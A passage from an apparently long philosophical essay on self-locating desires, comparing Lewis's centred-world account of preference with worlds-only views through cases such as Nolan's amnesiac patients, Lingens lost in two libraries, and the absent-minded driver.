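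The defender's reply is much stronger here than it was for the cat. Wednesday evening will come whatever Lewis does, so merely wishing it were Wednesday evening is as idle as the wish for Friday. By the time he feels relieved, there is nothing left to decide about this year's admissions. The defender can treat his relief as a reaction to learning what time it is, and so where he is in a history he already knew.

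Lewis could bring the end of his work forward by resigning on Monday. As with the god and the rock, he can't move himself to a later time, but he can change what is over by now. His resignation doesn't require a centred preference, because a preference for the event "Lewis spends fewer evenings on admissions" explains it well enough. To isolate the preference about time, one would have to keep the amount of work the same and vary only whether it is past or future. Preferring it to be past is an example of *future bias*, which can lead someone to make inconsistent choices at different times.

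The reply also leaves Lewis's pleasure unexplained. If he only ever wanted a certain history to be actual, he already had what he wanted on Monday. The defender then has to say that people are regularly and predictably pleased to get something they never wanted, in the sense of "want" that matters for choice. The defender can accept this, since feelings needn't follow preferences exactly, but the worlds-only view then accounts for only some of what people ordinarily call wanting.

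Lewis once said something similar about a desire that was impossible to fulfil. Nolan quotes him as having "no idea" whether he had it, because it was too disconnected from his conduct for him to tell. A defender of the worlds-only view could make the same objection about the gods. Nolan answers that desires show themselves in many ways besides choices, and he uses this to defend some desires that Lewis's theory can't represent.

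### Wanting a world without oneself

Lewis's theory can represent some strange desires. He supposes he might want to be an ordinary poached egg, one that doesn't walk or talk. No world contains a poached egg similar enough to him to be his counterpart, so "Lewis is a poached egg" is the empty event. But the property of being a poached egg has instances, so some centred worlds have a poached egg at the centre, and those can be the content of his desire.

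The desire never to have existed is harder for Lewis to represent. He can represent the desire to stop existing with centres whose lives end early. But someone who wishes they had never existed wants a world that they are not in, and every centre exists in its own world.

Nobody could have the desire never to have existed and also have it satisfied, since only people who exist can want anything. Nolan argues that we can still recognise this desire in what people say, in resentment towards their parents, or in irritation when the subject comes up. Someone who had it might also pay a charlatan who claimed to have a time machine and offered to erase them from history. The offer makes no sense, but the desire helps to explain why they accepted it.

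Nolan invents a character called Sadsack who wants above all not to exist. Sadsack may still have preferences among the worlds that don't contain him, such as preferring those where the Axis powers lose the Second World War. If he has to exist, he would rather lose consciousness quickly than go dancing. His preferences are intelligible enough for us to predict what he would do, even if we might think there is something wrong with him.

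People who are nothing like Sadsack can also rank worlds in which they don't exist. Many people prefer that the Axis lose the war, even if that meant they themselves would never have existed. Nolan gives a more personal example. In one world, his parents are kidnapped, separated and tortured to death six months before the time of his actual conception. In another, they stay together and are happy, even though they learn they can't have children. He exists in neither world, but he much prefers the second. U can represent that preference, but V, as Lewis defines it, can't.

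Lewis would represent the wartime preference as a desire to live in a world where the Axis loses. Some people do have that desire. They might be glad of the Allied victory only because they would not have been born without it, or only because they want to have been on the winning side. But a person who hates dictatorship, or who has disinterested reasons for wanting the death camps stopped, wants the Axis to lose whether or not they exist to enjoy it.

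### The crusader and the snob

Lewis knew that his theory treats unselfish desires this way. He compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to be somewhere nice, the snob in ordinary space and the crusader in the space of possible worlds. Lewis hopes the comparison improves the snob's reputation more than it damages the crusader's.

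Nolan thinks it misdescribes the crusader. Wanting there to be no suffering is different from wanting not to share a world with it, which he calls "cosmic squeamishness". To tell them apart, we might ask someone to imagine a world full of massacres and cruelty in which she never existed. The thought may distress her if she wants there to be no suffering, but she may not mind if she is squeamish, since she isn't there. We might also suspect squeamishness in someone who always describes suffering in relation to herself, hates it more when it is nearby, and reacts to it as if it were contagious.

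Nolan suggests paraphrasing this sort of desire as a conditional, which here would be "if I exist, there is no suffering". A world without the person satisfies that conditional automatically. If we give a satisfied desire a value of 1 and an unsatisfied one 0, the two people have these preferences:

| What the person wants | She exists, no suffering | She exists, suffering | She never exists, no suffering | She never exists, suffering |
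|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no suffering | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She doesn't share a world with suffering | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only in the last column. Lewis's function covers only the first two columns, so it is the same for all of these people. The worlds-only view can represent the difference between them, because each column describes a kind of world and each row gives that kind a single value.

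Lewis had a reason to find his analogy more natural than most people would, because he believed that other possible worlds are concrete places, as real as our own. If so, what is contingently true for someone depends on which world they are in, and Nolan observes that it is then hard to see what a desire about contingent matters could be except a desire about one's location. If every possible misery exists in some world, the crusader can only hope to be in a different one. Someone who thinks that other possible worlds are mere descriptions has no such reason to liken the crusader to the snob.

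### Does it matter if choosers always exist?

A follower of Lewis might grant that the humanitarian and the squeamish person have different desires, but deny that the difference matters for decisions. Anyone making a choice knows that they exist, so every outcome they consider is one in which they exist at some time, even if they die soon afterwards. Worlds without them have a probability of zero whichever act they choose, so the values of those worlds don't affect any expected value.

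Nolan's first answer is that philosophers want to understand minds as well as predict choices. It would be interesting to learn that humanitarians really are like snobs, but a model that ignored the difference couldn't show whether they are, even if it predicted everyone's choices correctly.

Nolan also argues that the difference can affect choices. Suppose someone is deciding whether to read a novel in which the Axis wins. How she expects to react may depend on whether she thinks she wants the Axis to lose or only wants not to live in a world where it wins. Or suppose two people want an end to poverty, but one of them only wants to live in a world without it. Nolan guesses that this person would be more likely to accept a chance to avoid all contact with the poor. He admits that the guess rests on a hunch about which desires tend to go together.

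These two examples don't quite answer the follower of Lewis, because the reader of the novel and the person avoiding the poor both exist in every outcome they are comparing. Their attitudes to worlds where they don't exist are evidence about their characters, and so help us predict what they will do, but the values of those worlds don't enter into the calculation.

Nolan's last examples do involve those values. When Sadsack meets the time-travelling charlatan, he believes that one of his options leads to a world that never contained him. In another case, a humanitarian hallucinates that God has offered her a prize if she agrees to be erased from all existence. It would surely matter to her whether the prize was universal happiness or victory for the Axis. But these agents assign a positive probability to never having existed, which Nolan allows may be necessarily irrational. The follower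 of Lewis seems to be right that the missing values make no difference to what someone should choose if they are certain that they exist.

This defence sets aside people's preferences about worlds without them because no clear-headed choice depends on those preferences. By that standard, however, Lewis would also have to set aside the bare wish to be on the tallest mountain, and probably the relief by the fire. If relief is good evidence of what someone wants, then so is regret about a war that ended before they were born.

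For the same reason, a defender of the worlds-only view can't dismiss the gods' wish on the grounds that it never guides a choice, and then object that the centred view omits Sadsack's preferences, which hardly ever guide one either. They might reply that somebody's decision could bring about a world without Nolan, for example if his parents decided not to have children, whereas nobody's decision could settle which god I am. That difference is real, but it matters only if preferences should depend on the kind of thing that decisions settle, and supporters of the centred view reject that premise.

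The worlds-only view also needs a small repair here. U can assign a number to each world without Sadsack. But if he is certain that he exists, the event "Sadsack never exists" has probability zero, and Jeffrey's formula leaves its utility undefined. Nolan suggests allowing conditional probabilities even when the condition has probability zero. Sadsack could then say how likely an Axis victory would be if he had never existed, and average the utilities of the worlds without him accordingly.

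### Adding a value for being absent

Nolan thinks a repaired version of Lewis's theory would mainly need a way to represent an agent who is absent from a world. The simplest way is to add "absent" to the list of centres, so that V(w,absent) is the value of w for an agent who isn't in it. *Careful What You Wish* considers such a device, a "null individual" that can serve as the centre when Lois Lane wishes she had never existed. Dilip Ninan had mentioned the device as a fix for a different problem, but considered it ad hoc.

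With the extra centre, we can write down Sadsack's preferences. Suppose V(w,absent) is 10 if the Axis loses and 6 if it wins. In worlds that contain him, V(w,c) might be 3 if he quickly loses consciousness and 0 if he goes dancing. This gives a value to everything he cares about. The humanitarian and the squeamish person also now get different values in the last column of their table.

The repair makes the worlds-only view partly right. V(w,absent) specifies no place in w, so the value of a world without Sadsack depends on the world alone. His preference for an Allied victory in those worlds is a preference about whole worlds, and Lewis can no longer say that every desire is a desire to be located somewhere. But in worlds that contain the agent, V can still vary from one place to another, so the prize-winner, the cat and the god can keep their centred preferences.

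It is also unclear *whose* absence the extra centre represents. Pairing the actual world of Nolan's story with "absent" seems to describe a world exactly like Sadsack's own, with Sadsack in it, except that none of its inhabitants is *me*. But Sadsack wants a world with no Sadsack. We could allow the "absent" centre only in worlds where Sadsack doesn't exist, but this rule picks him out by name, so the repair works smoothly only for an agent who knows its own identity. A Sadsack who had forgotten who he was wouldn't know which worlds the rule covered.

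### When a desire fits a world

Turner asks when a desire *fits* a world, meaning that things in that world are as the desire represents them. If desires are for properties, as Lewis thinks, the natural answer is that a person's desire fits a world when the person has the desired property in that world. But many philosophers think nothing can have a property in a world where it doesn't exist. Together, these claims imply that a desire can fit only worlds that contain the person who has it.

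This account rules out worlds that should satisfy people's desires. Sadsack's desire not to exist should fit every world without him, but on this account it fits none. Turner's wish for world peace should likewise favour a peaceful world over one full of war, even if he exists in neither. But because he doesn't exist in either world, in both he lacks the property of being such that there is world peace.

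Turner's solution borrows Kit Fine's distinction between being true *in* a world and being true *at* it. A proposition has to exist in a world to be true in it, but to be true at a world it only has to describe that world correctly when we consider it from outside. Someone who thinks that the proposition "Leibniz doesn't exist" has Leibniz himself as a constituent, and so can't exist without him, can still say that it is true at worlds without Leibniz, since we can consider it here and it describes those worlds correctly. Turner applies the distinction to properties, so that Sadsack has non-existence *at* every world that lacks him, though he doesn't have it *in* any world.

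To make this precise, Turner associates each property F with a function p_F, which takes a person and returns a proposition. If F is non-existence, then p_F(Sadsack) is the proposition that Sadsack doesn't exist. If F is being such that there is world peace, p_F returns the proposition that there is world peace, whoever the person is. The revised account is then:

a desire for F, held by a person S, fits a world w if and only if p_F(S) is true at w.

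Sadsack's desire now fits the worlds without him, and Turner's wish fits the peaceful world whether or not Turner is in it.

One might object that "Sadsack is non-existent" ascribes a feature to Sadsack, while "it is not the case that Sadsack exists" does not. Only the second would be true at a world without him, and the objector denies that it results from combining Sadsack with a property. Turner is unsure what to make of this distinction, but if we grant it, he says, we should take the object of the desire to be the function itself and stop calling it a property. He admits that this may be a retreat from Lewis's original theory, but he thinks the new position is more secure, because desires keep their first-person character and can also be satisfied at worlds where the people who have them don't exist.

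The revised account preserves what Lewis wanted to say about the gods. If both want to live on the tallest mountain, they want the same thing, since the same function describes both desires. The function returns a proposition that is true at their world for the god who throws manna and one that is false there for the god who throws thunderbolts, so only the first has what he wants.

But the function returns a proposition only once we supply a person, and then the world alone settles whether that person's desire fits. So each desire whose owner we can name has a corresponding event, which a defender of the worlds-only view would like to use in its place. The gods can do this too. Each can work out that the manna-thrower's desire fits their world and that the thunderbolt-thrower's doesn't, and still wonder whether his own desire fits.

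## Can a desire about oneself be restated as a desire about the world?

If wanting to be well were always the same as wanting some event to happen, the worlds-only view could describe the desire in terms of that event, without the "I". There are at least five ways to look for such an event, and a case of Nolan's is a good test for all of them. Two amnesiacs, D and E, wake up in identical-looking hospital wards. The staff tell both that D is in Ward 1 and faces hours of painful surgery, while E is in Ward 2 and will probably recover smoothly. Each patient knows that he is one of the two, but not which one.

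Both patients hope not to be D. E has what he hopes for and D doesn't, so E seems lucky, although Nolan adds that it is hard to see how E could have been unlucky in this respect.

To give the patients something to decide, suppose that one of them finds both medical charts in a drawer. If he swaps them, E will have the surgery and D, who would be fine without it, will go home. Let w₁ be the world in which he leaves the charts alone and w₂ the world in which he swaps them. If being well is worth 1 and having the surgery 0, then "I am well" has these values:

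V(w₁,D) = 0, V(w₁,E) = 1, V(w₂,D) = 1, V(w₂,E) = 0.

If the patient assigns probability p to being D, swapping the charts has an expected value of p and leaving them alone has an expected value of 1 − p. An unscrupulous patient will therefore swap them if he thinks he is probably D. A good restatement would rank worlds so that he makes the same choice.

### Using the patient's name

The simplest restatement replaces "I" with a name. D's desire becomes "D is well", an event that favours w₂, and E's becomes "E is well", which favours w₁. Once the patients remember their names, these rankings lead them to the right choices.

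But if D finds the charts before he remembers his name, he doesn't know which ranking is his. "D is well" favours swapping the charts whatever p is, yet if D thinks he is probably E, he will leave them alone because he wants to be well. The hope of not being D is even harder to restate. For D it becomes the hope that D is not D, which no world satisfies, and for E the hope that E is not D, which every world satisfies.

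Beliefs have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains it with John Perry's example of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper who was making a mess, when the sugar was coming from his own cart. If Perry had forgotten his own name, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and still kept looking for him. The other shoppers could have believed it too, without checking their own carts.

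Names can also fail when nobody has forgotten anything. In another of Perry's cases, a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both believe the bear is attacking John, but John curls up while David runs for help. The belief they share can't explain why they behave differently.

Perry gave each attitude two objects, and Lewis describes how this works for belief. Applied to desire, the first object of D's wish is the pair of D and the property of being well. D's mother has a wish with the same first object, so in a good sense she and D want the same thing. The second object is a function that takes any person and returns the pair of that person and being well. D and E share this second object, which explains what each would do with the charts. The event "D is well" corresponds only to the first object. Lewis was sure that Perry's scheme worked as well as his own, but he doubted that the extra complexity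 had any benefit.

### Is "I" different from other names?

Some philosophers think these failures show nothing special about the self. In Perry's story, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library and reads his own biography without realising whose it is. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that this is at best another instance of the puzzle about George Orwell and Eric Blair, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, and that whatever explains that puzzle should also explain Lingens's case. Ofra Magidor argued similarly in 2015. A follower of Frege would say that "you are in the Stanford library" and "Lingens is in the Stanford library" express different propositions, so Lingens has not learned every relevant truth.

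On this approach, D wants D to be well when he thinks of D as "I", but may not care when he thinks of D as "D". This fits his behaviour with the charts without using centred worlds. But it gives the worlds-only view limited support, because D is well in exactly the same worlds however he thinks of himself. If the way he thinks of himself affects what he does, a ranking of worlds can't fully explain his behaviour. Cappelen, Dever and Magidor deny that Lewis has identified what is missing, but their own account also needs something finer than a set of worlds.

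Cappelen and Dever also object that Lewis's properties don't explain what makes a desire about oneself. D could want his mother to have the property of being well. He must want it *for himself*, and they say Lewis leaves this notion unexplained. A follower of Lewis can answer that it is a rule for reading the model, by which the centre of a centred world stands for whoever has the attitude. Any theory on which a claim is true for one speaker and false for another needs a similar rule. That seems a fair answer, although it explains only how to use centred worlds, not what it is to think of oneself as oneself.

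Nolan deliberately leaves the choice of theory open. Everyone in this dispute can agree with his observation that seeing a ball fly towards me affects me differently from seeing one fly towards D, however we describe the difference.

### Using a description

A description might work where a name fails, if the patient can't help knowing that he fits it. "The patient who found the charts is well" describes an event, because w₁ and w₂ each split into finer worlds according to whether D or E found the charts. Like "the person the staff ask gets the prize", it gives the right answer as long as the description fits only one patient.

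The description fails if both patients find charts. Lewis describes a similar difficulty for Lingens, who is lost in a library and wants to find his way out. In some worlds, several people lost in libraries have every property that Lingens believes he has, but only some of them get out. Lewis answers "yes and no" to whether Lingens wants to live in such a world, because Lingens wants to be one of those who get out and doesn't want to be one of those who don't. A ranking of worlds gives each such world only one number, whether or not Lingens is one of those who get out.

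A longer description may rule out the other patient, but the patient must also know that he fits it. "The patient who was born in Lisbon" might fit D alone and still be useless to him if he has forgotten where he was born. He may be sure only of facts that are true of both patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Perry's argument works against any description without indexicals, since we can always imagine that Perry believes the person who fits it is making a mess and doesn't realise that he is that person.

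He could say "the patient with *this* headache", but "this" is another indexical. Lewis agrees that perception can help. If Lingens becomes convinced that exactly one person in his world is in his perceptual situation, his books may tell him who that person is. But he must already believe that *he* is in that situation, which is a belief about himself. Most people can find a description that they know fits only them, so for them this restatement works well enough in practice.

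### Counting everyone who fits

When a description fits several people, one could count all of them. Let F(w) be the set of places in w that fit what the patient knows about himself, and let n(w) be the number of these places. He could rank worlds by a sum or by an average:

S(w) = Σ V(w,c), summing over the places c in F(w), and A(w) = S(w)/n(w).

The sum and the average each give a world a single number, so the worlds-only view allows both. In both w₁ and w₂, one patient is well and the other has surgery, so the sum is 1 and the average is 0.5 in each world. Under either formula, the patient no longer has any reason to swap the charts or leave them alone.

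The average leads to the same choices as the selfish desire as long as the patient thinks he is equally likely to be in any of the places that fit. For him, the expected value of a world w is then Σ (1/n(w)) · V(w,c), which is A(w), so if he values worlds by A, he will choose as a selfish patient would.

But suppose he finds a letter addressed to D under his pillow, and his probability of being D rises to 0.7. Swapping the charts is then worth 0.7 to a selfish patient and leaving them alone is worth 0.3, although the average over both patients is still 0.5 whether or not the charts are swapped. He could average over only those patients who have found such a letter, but then his ranking of worlds will change every time he learns something about himself, even though what he wants has not changed.

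The sum has another problem when the number of people varies. If a third world contains three such patients, each with a mild illness that makes their situation worth 0.4, its sum is 1.2 and its average is 0.4. Wanting to be well gives nobody a reason to want there to be more patients, but the sum ranks this world above w₁ only because it has more of them, even though each is worse off than E is in w₁.

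Ferrante (2008), in *“Chooser dependant” preferences, and attitudes de se*, connects rankings that ignore one's own part in the world with the "veil of ignorance" of the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi and Rawls ask what people would choose for a society if they didn't know which position in it would be theirs. Behind the veil, a selfish person may choose much as an impartial person would, but only until they find out who they are. E will be relieved to learn that he is E, but he would have no reason to be if he wanted only a high average.

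### Worlds that differ only in who is who

One could instead add more worlds for the patient to rank. According to *haecceitism*, two worlds can be alike in every quality and still differ in which individual is which. Suppose w₁* is exactly like w₁ except that the two patients have traded places. In w₁*, the man who is actually in Ward 2 has D's body and history and is waiting for D's surgery. If w₁* is a real possibility, it explains how E could have been unlucky, since he could have been the man in Ward 1.

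Many philosophers reject possibilities that differ only in which individual is which. Builes, in *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, reports the arguments that such differences are redundant and undetectable. Facts about which point of space and time is which would also make general relativity indeterministic. On the other side, one can imagine an otherwise empty universe with two planets that are exactly alike, one of which is about to vanish. It is at least tempting to say that there are two possibilities, one for each planet. Builes thinks that first-person versions of such cases are especially compelling.

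Lewis's answer to the haecceitist doesn't depend on who is right about this. He imagines a haecceitist who objects that the two gods don't know everything about their world, because they don't know whether it is W or a duplicate in which they have traded places. Lewis grants that there is a duplicate and supposes that the god on the tallest mountain knows his world is W. That god still doesn't know which of the two mountains in W he lives on.

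The haecceitist might object that this god knows every proposition true in W, including the one he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". He does know that proposition, but the other god would use the same words to express a different one, which this god knows to be false. Since he doesn't know which god he is, he doesn't know which of the two propositions his own words express.

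We can say the same about the patients. The man who is D does better in w₁* than in w₁, and the man who is E does better in w₁. A patient who doesn't know which man he is doesn't know which of these rankings is his, so adding worlds brings back the problem with names.

Stalnaker blocks Lewis's answer by denying that anyone could be in the gods' position. According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, he thinks that people who are unsure who they are must also be unsure which world is actual. In each world that a person takes to be possible, there is then exactly one place that might be theirs. If we call this place c(w), any desire about oneself yields a ranking of those worlds:

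U(w) = V(w,c(w)).

Suppose the patient considers two worlds possible: x, in which he is D, and y, in which he is E. D has the surgery in both. "I am well" is false in x and true in y, so it picks out an event, and the patient can give the two worlds different probabilities. If we divide each world according to what happens to the charts, this ranking will also guide his choice.

Stalnaker defends ordinary propositions with an argument from communication. If D says "I am in pain" and a nurse believes him, she doesn't come to believe that she herself is in pain. It is easier to see how she could believe the very thing D told her if that thing is a set of worlds. Followers of Lewis have replied that people may assert ordinary propositions even when their beliefs are centred, or that the nurse forms a different centred belief suitably related to D's. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*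 treats this debate as unsettled, but finds it plausible that Lewis's two gods are impossible.

For the amnesiacs, however, it is hard to see how x differs from y. If the two wards and the two patients' thoughts are exactly alike, the worlds can apparently differ only in who is who, so Stalnaker seems to need haecceitism here. He would also have to give the patients opposite rankings. If x is actual, the place in it that D takes to be his own is D's, and the place that E takes to be his own is E's. So x is bad on D's ranking and good on E's, though their states of mind are the same. Tom's and Felix's rankings had the same drawback. Ninan notes that Stalnaker later accepted a modified theory of centred worlds, and that the pure possible-worlds theory now seems to have few advocates.

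### Putting the viewpoint into the world

*First-person realism* posits a spotlight like Grover's, but one that picks out a person instead of a moment. Builes defines it as the view that one's own perspective on the world is metaphysically privileged, although only from one's own point of view. The name comes from the philosopher Kit Fine, who discussed the view in 2005 without endorsing it.

Caspar Hare defends one version in *On Myself, And Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009). Hare holds that only the things I am directly aware of have the property of being *present*, so other people's pains exist but are not present. According to Tawara's *What is egocentric presentism?*, Hare argues for this view because it explains why it isn't irrational to care more about one's own experiences. On this view, a patient who prefers that another man have the surgery prefers a world in which no pain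 is present, which is a preference about how the world is.

Builes gives an argument much like the hospital case. A patient with no memories hears over the intercom that Bob will have a painful operation at noon and David won't. Noon arrives, nothing hurts, and he thinks "Thank goodness I'm David!" He already knew what would happen to Bob and to David, so, the argument goes, he must be glad about some further fact. This is Prior's argument about time, with people in place of times. Critics of Prior often use the comparison against him because they think an argument that also proves first-person facts must be flawed, but first-person realists accept both arguments.

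As a restatement, this one works perfectly. The world w₁ splits into one world in which D's viewpoint is privileged and another in which E's is, and each can have its own value. In general,

U(w with the viewpoint of c privileged) = V(w,c).

Every centred world now counts as a world, so "I am well" is an event and none of the patient's choices change. But the worlds-only view then rules out nothing, because any centred preference counts as a preference about worlds. The defender who argued from Friday and the mail also cannot accept this restatement, because that argument relied on the claim that picking out a viewpoint changes nothing in the world.

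The view also has to account for the other patient. Builes says that other people aren't zombies on this view, because each of them has a privileged viewpoint according to their own point of view. List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that four plausible claims can't all be true, although any three can: first-person realism, the denial of solipsism, the claim that reality isn't fragmented, and the claim that there is one world. During the operation, for example, "I am in pain" is a fact for D and "I am not in pain" is a fact for E. If both are genuine facts about one world, and the facts about a world must be consistent, we have a contradiction.

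List's earlier paper, *The many-worlds theory of consciousness* (2022), sketches a theory that gives up the assumption of a single world. Each conscious subject has a "first-personally centred world", and these are different ways of realising one third-personal world that everybody shares. D and E would live in different centred worlds but share the same third-personal world. The original question then becomes whether preferences should rank the shared world or the centred ones. First-person facts may well exist, as List believes, but someone could accept them and still hold that preferences should ignore them.

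### Taking the best chair

Economists have found a related problem even in people who know who they are. Amartya Sen describes a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host assigned them that chair, but may refuse to rush over and take it. Sen concludes that a person's preferences depend on who chooses, so he would give the guest one ranking for when they choose and another for when the host does.

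Ferrante wants to keep a single preference and explain the difference by what the guest prefers. The worlds-only view can capture some of these differences, because "Sen takes the best chair" and "the host gives Sen the best chair" describe different courses of events. Ferrante then compares "the 1998 Nobel prize winner in economics takes the best chair" with "I take the best chair". Although Sen won that prize, Ferrante thinks he would certainly favour the first. Someone can think that a prize winner ought to have the chair and still be embarrassed to take it themselves. Ferrante explains this with Lewis's theory, on which the speaker of the second sentence ascribes a property to himself.

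This example is less persuasive than the hospital example. Sen knows that he won the prize, so both sentences describe the same man in every world he thinks might be actual. If he ranks the sentences differently, he may be thinking of worlds in which somebody else won, and then his preference is about worlds. The word "I" is more useful for describing what several well-mannered guests have in common, as it was with the two cats.

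### What each restatement keeps

| Restatement | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A name | An ordinary event, which the patient's mother can also want | Guidance for a patient who has forgotten his name, and the desire that D and E share |
| A description | Guidance for a patient who knows that it fits only him | A value for worlds in which it fits both patients |
| A sum or average | One ranking for both patients; the average also preserves a selfish patient's choices while he is evenly unsure | The difference between his own pain and the other man's |
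| Worlds that differ in who is who | The thought that E could have been unlucky | Guidance for a patient who knows which world is actual but not who he is |
| Stalnaker's one place in each world | Ordinary propositions, and guidance under uncertainty | The possibility of the two gods, and a common ranking for patients in the same state of mind |
| First-person facts | All of the patient's preferences and choices | The claim that a viewpoint adds nothing to the world |

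A defender of the worlds-only view doesn't have to treat any of these as a translation. The sum and the average misdescribe what a frightened patient wants, but the defender could recommend one of them as what the patient *ought* to want. The need to change his desire would then be no objection, but the defender would have to give him a reason to change it.

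## How does an agent choose when it does not know where it is?

Someone who doesn't know where they are still has to act. Lewis thought decision theory could handle this with very little change, since perception would still alter an agent's probabilities, and these would still combine with its utilities to govern what it does. His general reason was that he took beliefs and desires to be whatever states play the roles that common-sense psychology gives them, and thought a systematic version of that psychology would look a lot like decision theory.

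Robert Stalnaker had used a similar picture to argue for ordinary propositions. On his account, a rational agent faces several possible futures, and its actions partly determine which one becomes actual. Its desires divide these futures into those to seek and those to avoid, while its beliefs determine which are relevant and how likely each is. This picture requires no distinctions finer than those between the agent's alternatives. Lewis agrees that this supports sets of worlds if the alternatives are always different worlds, but he thinks an agent can also face several alternatives within one world.

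### Two men in two libraries

In Lewis's example, Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, knows almost enough to get out. His books tell him that one amnesiac is lost on floor six of the Main Library at Stanford, where the way out is down, and another is lost on a lower floor of the stacks at Widener, Harvard's library, where the way out is up. He has worked out that he is one of the two, but not which.

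Each man can go up or down, and Lingens could be either man, which gives eight cases:

| What the two men do | Who gets out | If Lingens is at Stanford | If Lingens is at Widener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Only the man at Stanford | Case 1: good | Case 3: bad |
| Stanford up, Widener down | Neither | Case 2: bad | Case 4: bad |
| Stanford down, Widener up | Both | Case 5: good | Case 7: good |
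| Both go up | Only the man at Widener | Case 6: bad | Case 8: good |

Each row is one kind of world, so the eight cases cover only four kinds. By going down, Lingens brings about case 1, 3, 4 or 5, and by going up, one of the others. Case 1 is good for him and case 3 is bad, but they occur in the same world, at places about 3,000 miles apart, so a set of worlds can't include one without the other.

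Suppose Lingens cares only about his own escape and assigns probability q to being at Stanford. Going down then has expected value q, and going up has expected value 1 − q. If q is 1/2, he is indifferent. He can ignore the other man, whose choice doesn't affect whether Lingens escapes.

Case 1 is good and case 3 is bad because Lingens is selfish. If he cared equally about both men, the two cases would have the same value, since exactly one man gets out in each. His beliefs would still have to distinguish them, because changing his direction would have opposite effects in the two cases. If both men are going down and Lingens is the one at Stanford, going up instead would leave nobody free. If he is the one at Widener, going up instead would get both men out.

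This affects causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. In Lewis's version of 1981, as Rabinowicz explains in *Letters from Long Ago* (2009), an agent assigns values to whole worlds and divides its probability among *dependency hypotheses*. Each of these specifies completely how the things the agent cares about depend on its present actions. The utility of an act A is

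U(A) = Σ C(K) · V(A and K), summing over the dependency hypotheses K,

where C(K) is the agent's probability for K, and V(A and K) is the average value of the worlds in which the agent does A and K holds. Lewis treats dependency hypotheses as sets of worlds. But "my present actions" is an indexical phrase, and in a world where both men go down, a different hypothesis holds for each of them. So even a Lingens who values only whole worlds needs centred worlds in his beliefs if he is going to choose by this formula.

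### One policy for both men

The two men have the same evidence. Suppose they also reason in the same way, and so reach the same decision. Lingens can then ask which *policy* would be best for both of them to follow. A policy is a rule for what to do on each observation, wherever in the world someone makes it. Without clues, the only policies here have the form "go down with probability p", where each man randomizes with his own coin or die.

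The man at Stanford then gets out with probability p and the man at Widener with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of escapes is 1 for every p. An agent who values worlds by how many men escape has no reason to prefer one policy to another, just as the selfish man had no reason to prefer one direction over the other.

Both men get out only if the man at Stanford goes down and the man at Widener goes up, which has a probability of p(1 − p). An agent who values only the worlds where both escape should therefore choose p = 1/2, and will succeed 1/4 of the time. But if the agent only cares that somebody gets out, perhaps to send help to the other man, then p = 1 and p = 0 both guarantee success, because the man at Stanford is certain to escape in the first case and the man at Widener in the second.

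These preferences are all instances of one formula. If it is worth a for both men to get out, b for exactly one and 0 for neither, the policy has an expected value of

b + (a − 2b) · p(1 − p).

Tossing a fair coin is best when a is more than 2b, and a fixed direction is best when a is less than 2b. Neither condition depends on q, so an agent who values whole worlds can choose between these policies without any opinion about which of the two men it is.

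### How a policy turns observations into effects

Now suppose each man finds a bookplate naming a library. Each bookplate names the right library with probability 0.8, independently of the other. "My bookplate says Stanford" is an indexical observation, since it can be true for one man and false for the other in the same world. The policy "go down if your bookplate says Stanford and up if it says Widener" still has a definite effect on the world, just as Alice's policy of checking her mail on Fridays does. Each man gets out with probability 0.8, so both get out with probability 0.64, and neither does with probability 0.04.

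In general, an agent who values whole worlds can score a policy π by

EU(π) = Σ P(w | π) · U(w), summing over the worlds w,

where P(w | π) is the probability of w if everyone in the agent's position follows π. There is no centre in this sum. Evidence about the agent's place matters only because π can prescribe different acts for different observations.

Members of LessWrong developed *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to pick the policy that scores best by its initial probabilities, and then do whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. The usual procedure is to revise one's probabilities after an observation and then pick the best act. One can think of an updateless agent as the decision procedure itself, rather than as any particular person or copy who carries it out. Since there is only one procedure, the agent does not have to ask which copy it is.

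An agent of this kind will sometimes ignore good evidence about where it is. Suppose again that somebody has to get out to send help. If both men follow their bookplates, at least one of them escapes with probability 0.96. If both go down regardless, one of them is certain to escape. A selfish man whose bookplate says Widener would go up, because he is 80 per cent sure that his own way out is up. A man who wants help sent should go down, even though he is just as sure. If he is at Widener, going down does no harm, because the man at Stanford is getting out anyway. If the bookplate is wrong, he is at Stanford and has to go down, because the other man is at Widener and won't get out.

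The selfish man can't score policies by this formula as it stands, because his values have the form V(w,c) and the formula has room only for U(w). He would first have to decide whose escape counts when he looks at a world from outside. (Two selfish men might still agree on a policy that suits them both, but that would take a separate argument.)

### The absent-minded driver

Lewis's Lingens has centres in both his beliefs and his values, which makes it hard to see what each contributes. An example from economics separates them. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, worth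 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

The absent-minded driver's payoffs depend only on his complete journey. A journey that ends at home is worth 4 whether he thinks about it at the first junction or the second, so his preferences fit the worlds-only view. But he can be unsure which junction he is at, so he also has centred beliefs, which are beliefs about his place in the world.

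Suppose he plans to continue with probability p at any junction, using a fresh toss of a biased coin each time. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and ends up at the motel with probability p². The expected value of the plan is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, always exiting is worth 0, and a fair coin is worth 1.25.

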